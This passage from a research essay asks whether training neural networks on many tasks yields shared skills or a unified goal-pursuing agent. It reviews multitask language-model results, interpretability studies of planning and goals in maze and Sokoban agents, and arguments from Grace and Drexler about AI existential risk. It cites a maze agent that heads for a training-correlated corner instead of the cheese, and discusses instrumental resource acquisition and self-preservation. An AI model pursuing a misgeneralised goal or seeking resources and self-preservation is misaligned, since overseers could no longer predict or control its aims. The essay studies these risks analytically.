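| Sum, followed by brief training on 5% of the data | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Sum of separate SFT updates | −9.2 | −16.4 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the sum of the GRPO updates retains about 95% of the experts' performance. However, the base models already reach 80% and 90% of that performance without any training. The sum keeps 71% of the experts' gains for the small model and about half for the larger one. GRPO updates combine far better than SFT updates, but a substantial part of what the experts learned is lost until the model trains a little more.

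They then left one update at a time out of the sum for the small model. Without the science update, accuracy in science fell from 48.0% to 37.5%, close to the base model's 34.9%. Accuracy in the other three domains changed by 0.1 points on average. Leaving out any of the other updates also caused a large loss in that update's domain and little change elsewhere.

This resembles a collection of separate skills that one can add or remove. As with Distral, however, the separation was part of the design, because each update came from a training run on only one domain.

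The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained an expert on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes. Merging it with the mathematics expert lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in mathematics and 6.0 in the games, compared with the two separate experts. Merging it with the code expert lowered it by 3.3 points in code and 4.9 in the games. They suggest checking in advance whether plots of the tasks' S vectors overlap, but they tried this on only a few tasks.

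### Losses with chat and instruction following

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) found more interference with a different mixture of domains. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 8,000 prompts each for mathematics, chat and instruction following. Programs checked the mathematics answers and whether the model had followed instructions. Another language model judged the chat replies, because chat has no single right answer.

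| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Instructions, then chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Instructions, then chat, then mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |

Scores on untrained domains fell in five of six cases, by at most 1.9 points. Sequential training did more damage. The chat stage lowered the model's mathematics score by 4.6 points, which it recovered only by training on mathematics afterwards. By the end, the model had also lost 1.9 of the 9.9 points it had gained in instruction following. Mixed training scored 1.6 to 2.7 points below the experts in all three domains.

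Some of the shortfall in chat may come from the reward rather than interference. When Zhang and colleagues used a better judge, which first decides how to assess each prompt, the final chat score in the same sequence rose from 42.1 to 45.0, almost exactly the chat expert's score.

The order of training also mattered. Moving chat to the end of the sequence raised the chat score from 42.1 to 44.9 and lowered the mathematics score from 62.3 to 60.3. The effect was largest on a creative writing test with Qwen2.5-7B, where the base model scored 43.5, the model trained on chat last scored 46.8, and the model trained on mathematics last scored 35.4. Wang Yang and colleagues also found order effects, and the subtitle of their paper *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes the effects between domains as "asymmetric and order-sensitive".

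In their remedy, Zhang and colleagues treat the change made in each stage as a set of useful directions. In later stages, they strengthen by 20% the parts of each update that align with those directions and reduce by 80% the parts that oppose them. On Qwen3-4B, this method and the better judge together raised the average over all tests from 48.3 to 50.7.

They also tried removing the part of each update that lay along the old directions, which forced later training to be perpendicular to earlier training. The average drop in performance on earlier domains shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4, but the overall average reached only 48.7. This protected old skills but also prevented later domains from building on them, much as forcing gradients to be perpendicular did on Meta-World.

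### Damage that the angle between gradients misses

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following. In their learning curves, mixed training trails separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and the gap is smaller in code.

To look for the cause, they ran a much smaller experiment in which the model took one training step on mathematics and then one on chat. They updated only the last block and the output layer, which together hold 2.5% of the weights, and repeated the experiment 32 times with different prompts. After the chat step, they measured how much less likely the model had become to give a fixed set of mathematics answers it had written earlier.

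Conflict between the two gradients did not predict this damage. Its rank correlation with the damage was −0.19, and measuring conflict separately in each part of the network gave −0.22. If conflicting gradients had been the main cause, both correlations should have been clearly positive. In some runs, the parts of a block pulled strongly in opposite directions and cancelled out, leaving the overall cosine near zero. The near-zero cosines that Zhu and colleagues report could hide similar cancellation.

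A measure of how far the second step undid the first did better. Lin and colleagues looked for words (strictly, tokens) that the mathematics step had made less likely and the chat step then made more likely again. For such a word, let u be the first change in its log probability and d the second. The measure averages

(−u) × d

over all the words, counting the rest as zero. If the first step lowers a word's log probability by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1, the word contributes 0.02. This measure had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69.

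That correlation is modest and its interval is wide. The test answers were the model's own, right or wrong, so the damage is a change in behaviour and not necessarily a loss of accuracy. The experiment is still useful evidence that gradients can look harmless at one point in training while the updates that follow do harm.

Lin and colleagues also tested mixed GRPO on larger models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy in code fell from 33.1% to 26.0%, while mathematics and chat improved. They don't give results for a code expert of this size, so the loss could come from the code training itself rather than from mixing domains.

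The methods they compared included modular gradient surgery, by Min Cai and colleagues, which corrects conflicting gradients separately within each module of the network. It raised the code score on the large model to 38.6%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, though, it scored only 8.8% in code, about half the base model's 17.5%, while mixed GRPO scored 21.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that the same method slightly raised the overall average on Qwen3-4B, from 47.8 to 49.3.

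### Joint training ahead of the experts

*To Mix or To Merge* reports the best results for joint training. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples from many domains. They then trained five experts with GRPO, for mathematics, code, science, instruction following and the use of software tools, and one model on all five domains mixed together. Here are the scores on nine tests, with the expert for each test's own domain:

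| Test | Before GRPO | Expert | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| HLE (science) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
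| BFCL v3 (tools) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model beat the experts on six tests and averaged 1.0 point higher, despite less training. It trained for 1,000 steps across all five domains, while the experts trained for 400 steps each. The mathematics expert trained on 51,200 prompts, compared with about 32,000 mathematics prompts for the mixed model. When the experts trained for only 200 steps each, which made their combined total equal to the mixed model's, the mixed model's lead grew to 4.15 points.

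The experts also improved outside their own domains. Of 36 results on tests from other domains, 33 were better than before GRPO, and the other three fell by less than a point. Training on instruction following, for example, raised the AIME 2024 score by 11.8 points.

However, the jointly trained model's two code scores were lower than the expert's. Joint training also severely weakened the model's ability to check the steps of a solution, a loss that final-answer scores don't show.

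Merging the experts worked about as well as mixed training. Adding scaled versions of their updates gave an average score of 60.2, matching the experts' average on their own tests. Merging just two experts can help one domain and hurt the other. Combining the mathematics and code experts raised the score on AIME 2024 by 2.6 points but lowered it on LiveCodeBench v5 by 4.6.

### Comparing the experiments

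The table below gives each jointly trained model's average difference from the experts, in percentage points. Because the tests differ, only the sign and rough size are comparable.

| Experiment | Parameters | Mixed | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, LoRA | 1.5 billion | −1.7 | +1.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all weights | 1.5 billion | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all weights | 7 billion | −0.9 | +1.0 |
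| Zhang and colleagues, mathematics last | 4 billion | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | 4 billion | +1.0 | not tested |

The experimental results are more similar than the papers' conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues emphasise gains over the base model, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise losses on particular domains, but both found that mixed training performed slightly worse than the experts. These gaps are small compared with the one between IMPALA and its Atari experts. A pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so reinforcement learning may have to change it much less.

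The choice of domains probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The experiments that found little interference used only tasks whose answers or behaviour a program can check, and most of those tasks require step-by-step reasoning. The clearest losses involve chat, where training rewards a different style of answer and the judge is less reliable. But a program can also check Sudoku, and the games expert still merged badly with the others.

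Model size doesn't explain the differences between results. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the larger model lost slightly more from mixed training than the smaller one. In those of Lin and colleagues, mixed GRPO lowered the code score of a 30-billion-parameter model but raised that of an 8-billion-parameter one. The 30-billion-parameter model started with nearly twice the code accuracy of the smaller one, so its score had more room to fall.

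Sequential training is harder to compare because the domain trained last has an advantage and each sequence is only one of many possible orders. Zhu and colleagues trained on logic last, and in the small model, sequential training beat the expert by the largest margin on logic. Three domains can be ordered in six ways, of which Zhang and colleagues tested two.

Differences of one or two points may also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and their error ranges come from sampling several answers to each test prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the ranges are about 0.6 points for the mathematics average and 1.2 for chat. The 4.6-point drop in mathematics after chat training is far outside the range, but the 0.9-point drop in chat after mathematics training is not. Zhu and colleagues give a range of 1.6 points on their 500-question mathematics test, which is about what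 chance alone would produce with that many questions. Neither paper's ranges include the variation between training runs.

Lin and colleagues tested two variants of their method on Qwen3-8B-Base, one that weighted all domains equally and one that applied its corrections to random words. The average score fell from 37% to 18% with both variants, below the 22% the model scored without reward training.

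## What jointly trained networks share inside

To find out how a network performs its tasks, researchers have to examine its internal activity and interfere with it. Scores show only whether the tasks help or hurt each other. In the lever example, a shared rule earned the same reward as two stored positions. Measuring the weights isn't enough either, because the nearly perpendicular updates in language models show which way training moved the weights but not what they compute.

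### Four things that tasks can share

| What tasks share | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual features | Detecting a wall | A classifier trained on the network's activity in one task also detects walls in another, and removing that activity harms both tasks |
| Reusable behaviours | Remembering a direction, or walking through a door | Disabling certain units harms every task that needs the behaviour and spares the rest, and the network quickly learns new tasks that combine old behaviours |
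| A planning procedure | Comparing routes before moving | The activity reveals future actions in several tasks, and the same kind of edit to it changes what the agent does in each |
| A goal | Seeking the same object in different games | Editing one representation of the target redirects the agent in several games, while it still perceives the same things and has the same skills |

Sharing one of these doesn't imply sharing the others. A network could plan routes to many destinations with one procedure, as a satnav does, without having a goal common to all its tasks. Unified competence requires a shared procedure for choosing actions, but not a shared goal.

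The table relies on four methods. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Ablation switches off some units to find out which tasks depend on them. An intervention changes the activity so that it represents something else, to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. Recombination tests the network on a new task made of familiar parts.

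Similar activity in two tasks is weak evidence of sharing by itself. For example, Gato's activity was similar for tasks from the same domain, but those tasks also had similar inputs.

### Clusters of units in networks with many tasks

Some of the most detailed studies of networks trained on many tasks come from neuroscience. In a 2019 study, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 short laboratory tasks. A recurrent network feeds its units' activity back into itself, which gives it a memory. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo built on the 2019 study in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024).

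In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle and has to point in that direction, either immediately or after a delay. Other tasks require it to point the opposite way or to compare two stimuli. The network also receives a task identifier. Both groups trained their networks with supervised learning rather than reward.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each task. The units formed clusters, each active in a subset of the tasks. Switching off a cluster harmed performance on tasks that needed the same kind of computation and left the other tasks largely unaffected.

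To compare a unit's role in tasks A and B, they used

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V is the variance of its activity across stimuli in that task. A score of 1 means that the unit responds only in task A, and −1 means only in task B. At 0.5, the variance is three times as large in A as in B.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) repeats the experiment on 11 of the tasks, using one network with softplus units and one with tanh units. Softplus activity is always positive, while tanh activity ranges from −1 to 1. Both networks had 256 units and were more than 95% accurate on every task. For one pair of tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and making a perceptual decision, 74% of the softplus units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, but only 30% of the tanh units did.

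Both networks were trained on the same tasks, so the difference came from the type of unit. The tanh network may still have kept its tasks separate. A network with two units could store two separate signals, x and y, as (x, y), with one signal in each unit, or as (x + y, x − y), with both signals in both units. The signals remain separate either way, but a unit-by-unit test detects this only in the first case. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in their tanh networks once they looked beyond single units.

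Yang and colleagues also combined task identifiers, adding the one for pointing the opposite way to the one for pointing after a delay and subtracting the one for pointing at once. Given this combined identifier, the network pointed the opposite way after a delay. It had already practised that task under its own identifier, so the result shows that identifiers can be combined, but not that the network could perform a task it had never practised. The same arithmetic failed on tasks that involved matching stimuli.

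### Shared memory and new combinations

Driscoll and colleagues trained similar networks on 15 tasks and studied how their activity changed over time. Leaving out random noise, the activity h follows

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + Vu + b)

Here u contains the stimulus and the task identifier, W and V are weights, b is a constant for each unit, σ is the function that determines the unit's type, and τ sets how fast the activity changes. The weights are the same in every task, so only the inputs and the current activity can make the network behave differently from one task to another.

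For a given input, the network may have fixed points, which are patterns of activity that do not change over time. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the activity settles at the point on the ring that corresponds to that direction and stays there after the stimulus has gone. Driscoll and colleagues call a structure like this a dynamical motif.

To test whether tasks A and B share a motif, they gave the network a mixture of the two inputs,

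(1 − α)u_A + αu_B

and followed the fixed points as α rose from 0 to 1. If a fixed point moves smoothly all the way, the two tasks probably use the same structure. If it disappears or jumps, they may use different ones, although another way of mixing the inputs might still connect them.

One network was trained to point towards a remembered stimulus in one task and the opposite way in another. While the stimulus was present, its activity moved to a different place in each task. After that, the network used the same ring in both tasks to remember which way to point.

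Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs. This is evidence against the idea that networks share motifs only when they lack the capacity to give each task its own mechanism, at least for tasks as closely related as these.

The network trained on 15 tasks used some motifs across many tasks and others in very few. Switching off the units for delayed responses harmed only the tasks with a delay. Three tasks, two of which involved judging whether stimuli matched, had a stage unlike anything in the others, and a separate group of units handled that stage.

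The strongest evidence for shared components comes from testing whether a network can recombine them to learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on other tasks but held out one that required remembering a stimulus and then pointing the opposite way. They then froze all the network's weights and trained only a new task identifier, which added one weight per unit. The network learned the held-out task, and did so about as quickly when its earlier training had covered only two tasks, one involving memory and the other reversal. Learning was slower and less reliable when no earlier task had involved reversal.

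These networks therefore performed the 15 tasks by combining reusable behaviours, such as remembering and reversing a direction, rather than using one mechanism for everything or a separate one for each task. The tasks probably encouraged this, because researchers had designed them from a small number of common steps, whereas Atari games have much less in common.

The effect of training by reward is less clear. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that training on several tasks, whether by supervised or reinforcement learning, produced representations that help with new tasks. The form of the representations may also depend on how the tasks are related. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi link modular representations to tasks in which the right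 response depends on context.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent trained by reward. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the effects of its actions.

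The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about a square from those 32 numbers:

- The direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does.
- The direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, which fits a search that improves with time. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route.

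To find out whether the agent uses these routes, they edited them. Each probe has a vector w for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". They added this vector to the activity g at the chosen square:

g′ = g + w

They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option. The edits marked the short route as "never" and pointed the agent or box towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes. These are the success rates:

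| Edited layer | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across five sets of vectors, but the trained vectors were much more effective on average. The agent also completed whole levels by the route that the edit specified. The activity therefore helps determine the agent's moves as well as predicting them.

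This is good evidence of one planning procedure that works on many Sokoban levels, including some unlike those in training. But all the levels have the same rules and aim. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a similar agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Each agent learned only one game, so these results don't show that one agent trained on both would use the same planner for each. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

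### Two targets in one maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights, made from the same kind of convolutional blocks as IMPALA's. Other researchers had trained it with reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

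In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps.

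Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven channels were strongly active at the location of the cheese. The researchers then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the point where the paths separated changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

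They could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in one channel to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze, though less reliably when that part was far from the usual path to the top right. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must have carried information about the cheese's location.

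The corner had a separate influence. Mini and colleagues computed a cheese vector, the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. Applying both edits at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese vector had no effect, and neither did subtracting the corner vector, so neither vector simply sets how strongly the agent pursues something.

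Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representing a goal, but the channels may only represent where the cheese appears to be. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. An edit to a perceptual feature could make the agent "see" cheese somewhere and go there, even if its goal stayed the same. Showing that an edit changed the goal itself would require redirecting the agent while a probe still found the cheese in its true position.

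The experiment shows that training on one rewarded task can leave a network with two targets, because going to the cheese and going to the top right brought almost the same reward during training. The number of goals in a network therefore need not match the number of tasks.

### Extending these tests to several tasks

Researchers could use the methods in these two studies to test for sharing in a single agent trained on several games. They could train probes to predict the agent's future moves in one game, then use the resulting vectors to edit its plans in another. If the edits worked in both games, and disabling the same units stopped the agent from planning in both, a shared planner would be the most likely explanation.

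A failure would be harder to interpret, because the same planner might represent "left" with different activity patterns in two games, just as the two-unit network could store x and y in different ways. Researchers would then need to train new probes in the second game and check whether the plans develop through the same units and weights.

Ablation alone wouldn't be enough either. If disabling some units harms both games, they may only detect walls.

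### Whether more tasks leave fewer solutions

Some researchers expect training on many tasks to push networks towards shared representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. One of their reasons is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few.

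If Rᵢ is the set of representations that are good enough for task i, the set that can serve all N tasks is

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R_N

Adding a task can't enlarge the set of representations that work for every task. How much the set shrinks, if at all, depends on the tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible representations and each task rules out half of them. Ten tasks leave about one representation if they rule out halves independently, but 500 if they all rule out the same half. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) makes a related theoretical argument that convergence depends on whether the tasks together cover all the variables behind the data.

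The main evidence comes from 78 vision models. To compare two models, Huh and colleagues found the images nearest to a given image in each model's representation, then measured the overlap. If six of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the score for that image is 0.6. Models that performed better on a varied set of vision tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely when compared using captions and the matching pictures.

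The vision models differed in design, data and training objective, so this doesn't isolate the effect of having more tasks. Model size can also inflate similarity scores, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). After a correction based on shuffled data, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours, like the one Huh and colleagues used. So the representations of larger models do seem to be more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart the items are.

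Even complete agreement between representations would only show sharing of perceptual features, the first of the four kinds of sharing. For example, two agents could represent a maze identically but head for opposite corners.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform well and still be badly organised inside. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into separate pieces that the network uses in different contexts, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. A network with a fractured representation of arithmetic might have one mechanism for adding in calculus and another for adding in physics. If it learned a better method in calculus, it would not apply that method in physics.

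Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Because the inputs are just positions, researchers can also display every unit's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the result.

One study compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a project that evolved pictures step by step without a fixed target. The other learned to copy the finished skull by ordinary gradient training. The evolved network had a fairly orderly structure, and changing single weights varied meaningful parts of the picture. The trained network produced the same skull with a disorganised structure.

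This proves that networks with identical outputs can work very differently inside. It is weaker evidence about what causes the disorder, because the two networks differed in several ways, including that evolution changed the network's structure as well as its weights and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient training need not produce fractured representations, and that evolution towards a single fixed target probably would produce them. They also present the result as a reason to study large models, since a network that draws one picture can't show how common the problem is in a network with many tasks.

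Eleven channels and some other parts of the maze network all tracked the cheese. The network would count as fractured only if different copies of this signal controlled behaviour in different situations, which Mini and colleagues did not test.

The two hypotheses can both be true. A network with separate mechanisms for addition in calculus and physics can solve both kinds of problem. Adding tasks would rule out such a network only if some task required the two mechanisms to work together, or if a size limit or training penalty discouraged duplication. Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks shared memory across tasks even with plenty of spare units, though their training did penalise large weights and high activity.

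## From interference to separate skills: the argument and its premises

A network can store separate mechanisms for the same operation, but that doesn't show how often networks do so. One argument that they mostly do starts from interference between tasks:

1. Networks trained by reward on diverse tasks show interference, and weak transfer between distant tasks.
2. This shows that the tasks share little of what selects actions.
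3. A network whose tasks share little of this has no single goal-pursuing competence.
4. So task diversity does not by default produce a unified goal-pursuer.

The words "by default" leave room for agents whose designers build in a planner.

### How far the interference goes

The best evidence of interference comes from Atari, where one IMPALA network scored far below the separate experts. The best evidence of weak transfer comes from tests on new tasks. Gato's varied pretraining didn't help it learn Boxing, and *Scaling in Games* found that training on a greater variety of worlds helped mainly in related worlds.

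But much of the Atari gap came from unequal reward scales, and on DMLab-30 joint training helped on average. Language models trained on several domains mostly scored within about two points of the experts. Gato learned by imitation rather than from reward.

Someone defending the argument could drop the general claim and argue only that tasks with different graphics, controls and rules help each other very little. The evidence supports this fairly well for agents trained mainly on games or robot control, but less well for pretrained language models. In *To Mix or To Merge*, experts trained on one domain usually improved in the others too.

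### From weak transfer to separate mechanisms

Suppose a network used one mechanism to choose actions in every game. Practice in Pong would improve that mechanism, and the improvement should carry over to Breakout. After 40 games, the network would only have to learn how the 41st looks and works. If 40 games of practice hardly help with the next one, most of what the network learned was probably specific to individual games.

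But tasks' gradients can interfere only where the tasks share weights, so completely separate mechanisms wouldn't interfere. To see what we can infer from interference, it helps to construct two agents whose inner workings we know.

The first agent is a table of separate policies. A task identifier selects a page, and the page gives an action for every situation in that task. The score on each task depends only on the entries on its own page, so with two tasks the gradients have the form

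g₁ = (a, 0) and g₂ = (0, b)

The two tasks' gradients have an inner product of zero. Practice on one task never changes behaviour on the other, so there is no gradient interference and no transfer. With the same data and settings, each page learns exactly what a single-task expert would. This agent would look ideal on any measure of interference, even though its skills are entirely separate.

The table can even score lower than the experts if all its pages share one step size and the tasks' returns differ greatly in size. A lower score after joint training therefore doesn't prove that the tasks share any weights.

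The other agent walks through mazes. A perceptual layer estimates which squares are walls, and a planner finds a short route to the target through the squares that seem open. In task 1, the walls are dark and the floor is light. In task 2, the floor is dark and the walls are light. Let d be 1 for a dark square and −1 for a light one. The perceptual layer has a single weight w and estimates the probability that a square is a wall as

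p = σ(wd)

Task 1 needs a large positive w and task 2 a large negative one. The planner also has a weight, v, which controls how much it prefers shorter routes, and raising v helps in both tasks. At some point in training, the gradients for w and v might be

g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−3, 1)

Their inner product is −9 + 1 = −8 and their cosine is −0.8, so they conflict severely. If w settles at 0, the agent treats every square as equally likely to be a wall or floor and navigates poorly in both tasks. The same planner chooses the actions in both tasks, and its part of the inner product is positive. Someone who had only the scores and the overall gradients would miss this and report strong negative transfer.

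As in the lever example, a task identifier z, equal to 1 in task 1 and −1 in task 2, would remove the conflict. With p = σ(wzd), both tasks need a large positive w, and the planner does not have to change.

So an agent can have no interference and share nothing, or have severe interference and share the whole of its planner.

### Interference as weaker evidence

A defender of the argument could reply that two invented agents show only that the inference isn't certain. Interference might still make separate skills more likely, and how much more depends on how often each kind of network would produce interference.

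Say that 90% of networks with separate skills would show negative transfer on Atari, and that 80% of networks with a shared planner would too. If both kinds seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing negative transfer raises the probability of separate skills from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

These figures are made up, but there is reason to expect the two rates to be close. Most networks in these experiments share their perceptual layers by design, so conflict can arise there whatever the later layers do. Some conflict also occurs in the critic, which doesn't choose actions.

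Weak transfer would be much better evidence of separate skills if the tasks looked alike and had the same controls, because a shared planner should then help with a new goal almost at once. If 20% of networks with a shared planner and 80% of networks with separate skills would fail such a test, a failure would raise a 50% probability of separate skills to 80%. The Atari results are much less informative because the games differ in nearly everything.

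### What positive transfer shows

Positive transfer has the same limits. The table agent could use a shared perceptual layer, so that both tasks train the same wall detector but keep their own lists of actions. If walls look the same in both tasks, practice on one will improve the score on the other, so joint training helps even though the agent still chooses actions separately for each task.

A network can also use one planner for all its tasks and show no positive transfer. The planner may already be as good as the tasks require, or the score may be close to its maximum, as on Gato's apple-collecting task.

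Positive transfer and gradient interference each rule out the original table, whose pages can't affect one another. If practice on one task changes behaviour on another, for better or worse, the tasks must share something that training can change. Measuring the gradients in each part of the network separately can help locate what they share. In the maze agent, this would place the conflict in the perceptual layer, but gradients alone can't show what that layer does.

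### One competence and one goal

If tasks share little, it seems almost true by definition that the agent has no single competence. When each task has its own way of choosing actions, no single ability underlies them all. There would then be no planner to apply a goal learned in one task to unfamiliar situations.

However, a small shared part of a network can account for most of what the network does. A very small actor was enough for ten Meta-World tasks in McLean and colleagues' experiments. A planner could also occupy a tiny part of a large network, so an overall measure of shared weights or activity might not detect it.

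Something also has to choose between the skills. The table agent uses the task identifier, which takes no ability. But to open a locked door it has never seen, a network with separate skills for finding objects, carrying them and turning keys has to choose those skills in the right order. A selector that could do this for almost any goal would itself be a general ability to pursue goals, even if it chose among hundreds of separate skills. So the claim that tasks share little of what selects actions must also hold for the selector.

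Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks had no such selector, since they could combine old behaviours in a new task only after training had found the right task identifier.

Even a network with no single competence might have a single goal. Unity of competence concerns how the network chooses actions, while unity of goals concerns what those actions bring about. The two can vary independently:

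| | One goal | Many goals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared competence | An agent uses the same planner in every game, always to collect gold coins | A delivery robot uses one route planner to reach whatever address it receives |
| Separate skills | A household robot has thousands of fixed responses that together keep the house tidy | A network stores an unrelated policy for each of 57 games |

The household robot is based on an example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a critical review of the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. Grace imagines a system built from a huge number of rules, such as one that moves the robot north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot could tidy a house reliably by following these rules. But it doesn't search for ways to tidy, so we wouldn't expect it to find strange new ones or to cope well with a very different house.

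Separate skills with one goal can still do harm. A company might use one program to set prices, another to write advertisements and a third to draft letters to politicians, all trained to raise its profits. Even without a shared planner, they could push towards profit in ways nobody intended. But the harm would be easier to anticipate, because each could act only in situations its own training had prepared it for.

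The delivery robot has the opposite combination: it is very good at reaching places but has no destination of its own, so where it goes depends on who supplies the address. Finding a unified competence in a network therefore wouldn't show that the network had a dangerous goal, or any lasting goal. If its other steps held, the argument from interference would count against the general competence that would let a network pursue a goal in new settings, but it would not show that a collection of skills had no common goal.

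### Drexler's case for separate services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) comes closest to making the argument from interference. He proposes that general AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one agent that does everything. He considers what it would take to train a single undifferentiated system to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research. Citing the Distral paper by Teh and colleagues, he points out that transfer is difficult even between similar games, and asks why anyone would expect an advantage from training on radically different tasks together.

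Drexler expects developers to get better results by training components in depth and reusing them. For example, children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system trained only on roads could learn too little about this behaviour. It would do better to use a separate component that had learned about human behaviour in many places. He regards this reuse as a powerful kind of transfer.

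He also argues that unneeded abilities use up resources, so strong optimisation for one task tends to remove them. He compares this to vehicle design, where one vehicle can't have both the speed of a race car and the passenger capacity of a bus.

Drexler uses multitask evidence to support a prediction that developers will design AI systems with separate components, as in Distral. The difficulty of transfer is a reason to build systems this way, but it doesn't show that a network trained on everything would divide itself into separate skills. Distral is also evidence that tasks can benefit from a shared policy. The later results for language models weaken the argument from training costs, since one network trained on five domains slightly outperformed five expert models on average.

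Drexler also mentions DeepMind's multi-game Atari work, in which training has to adjust each game's reward scale. He uses it to argue, without appealing to interference, that rewards are training signals and not a measure of what an agent values.

Some of his own evidence favours sharing. He describes a Google system that learned to translate 12 language pairs with one network. The network had 278 million weights, no more than the network for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Its activity was similar for sentences with the same meaning in different languages and clearly different for sentences with other meanings.

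Drexler mainly uses this system to argue that shared knowledge doesn't require a broad goal. A translation system could know about sport, politics and human motives and still do nothing but translate text. He argues that acquiring resources or preserving oneself helps mainly with goals that have no clear end, so a system with a bounded task would gain nothing from either. This argument supports the distinction between competence and goals even if his doubts about joint training prove wrong.

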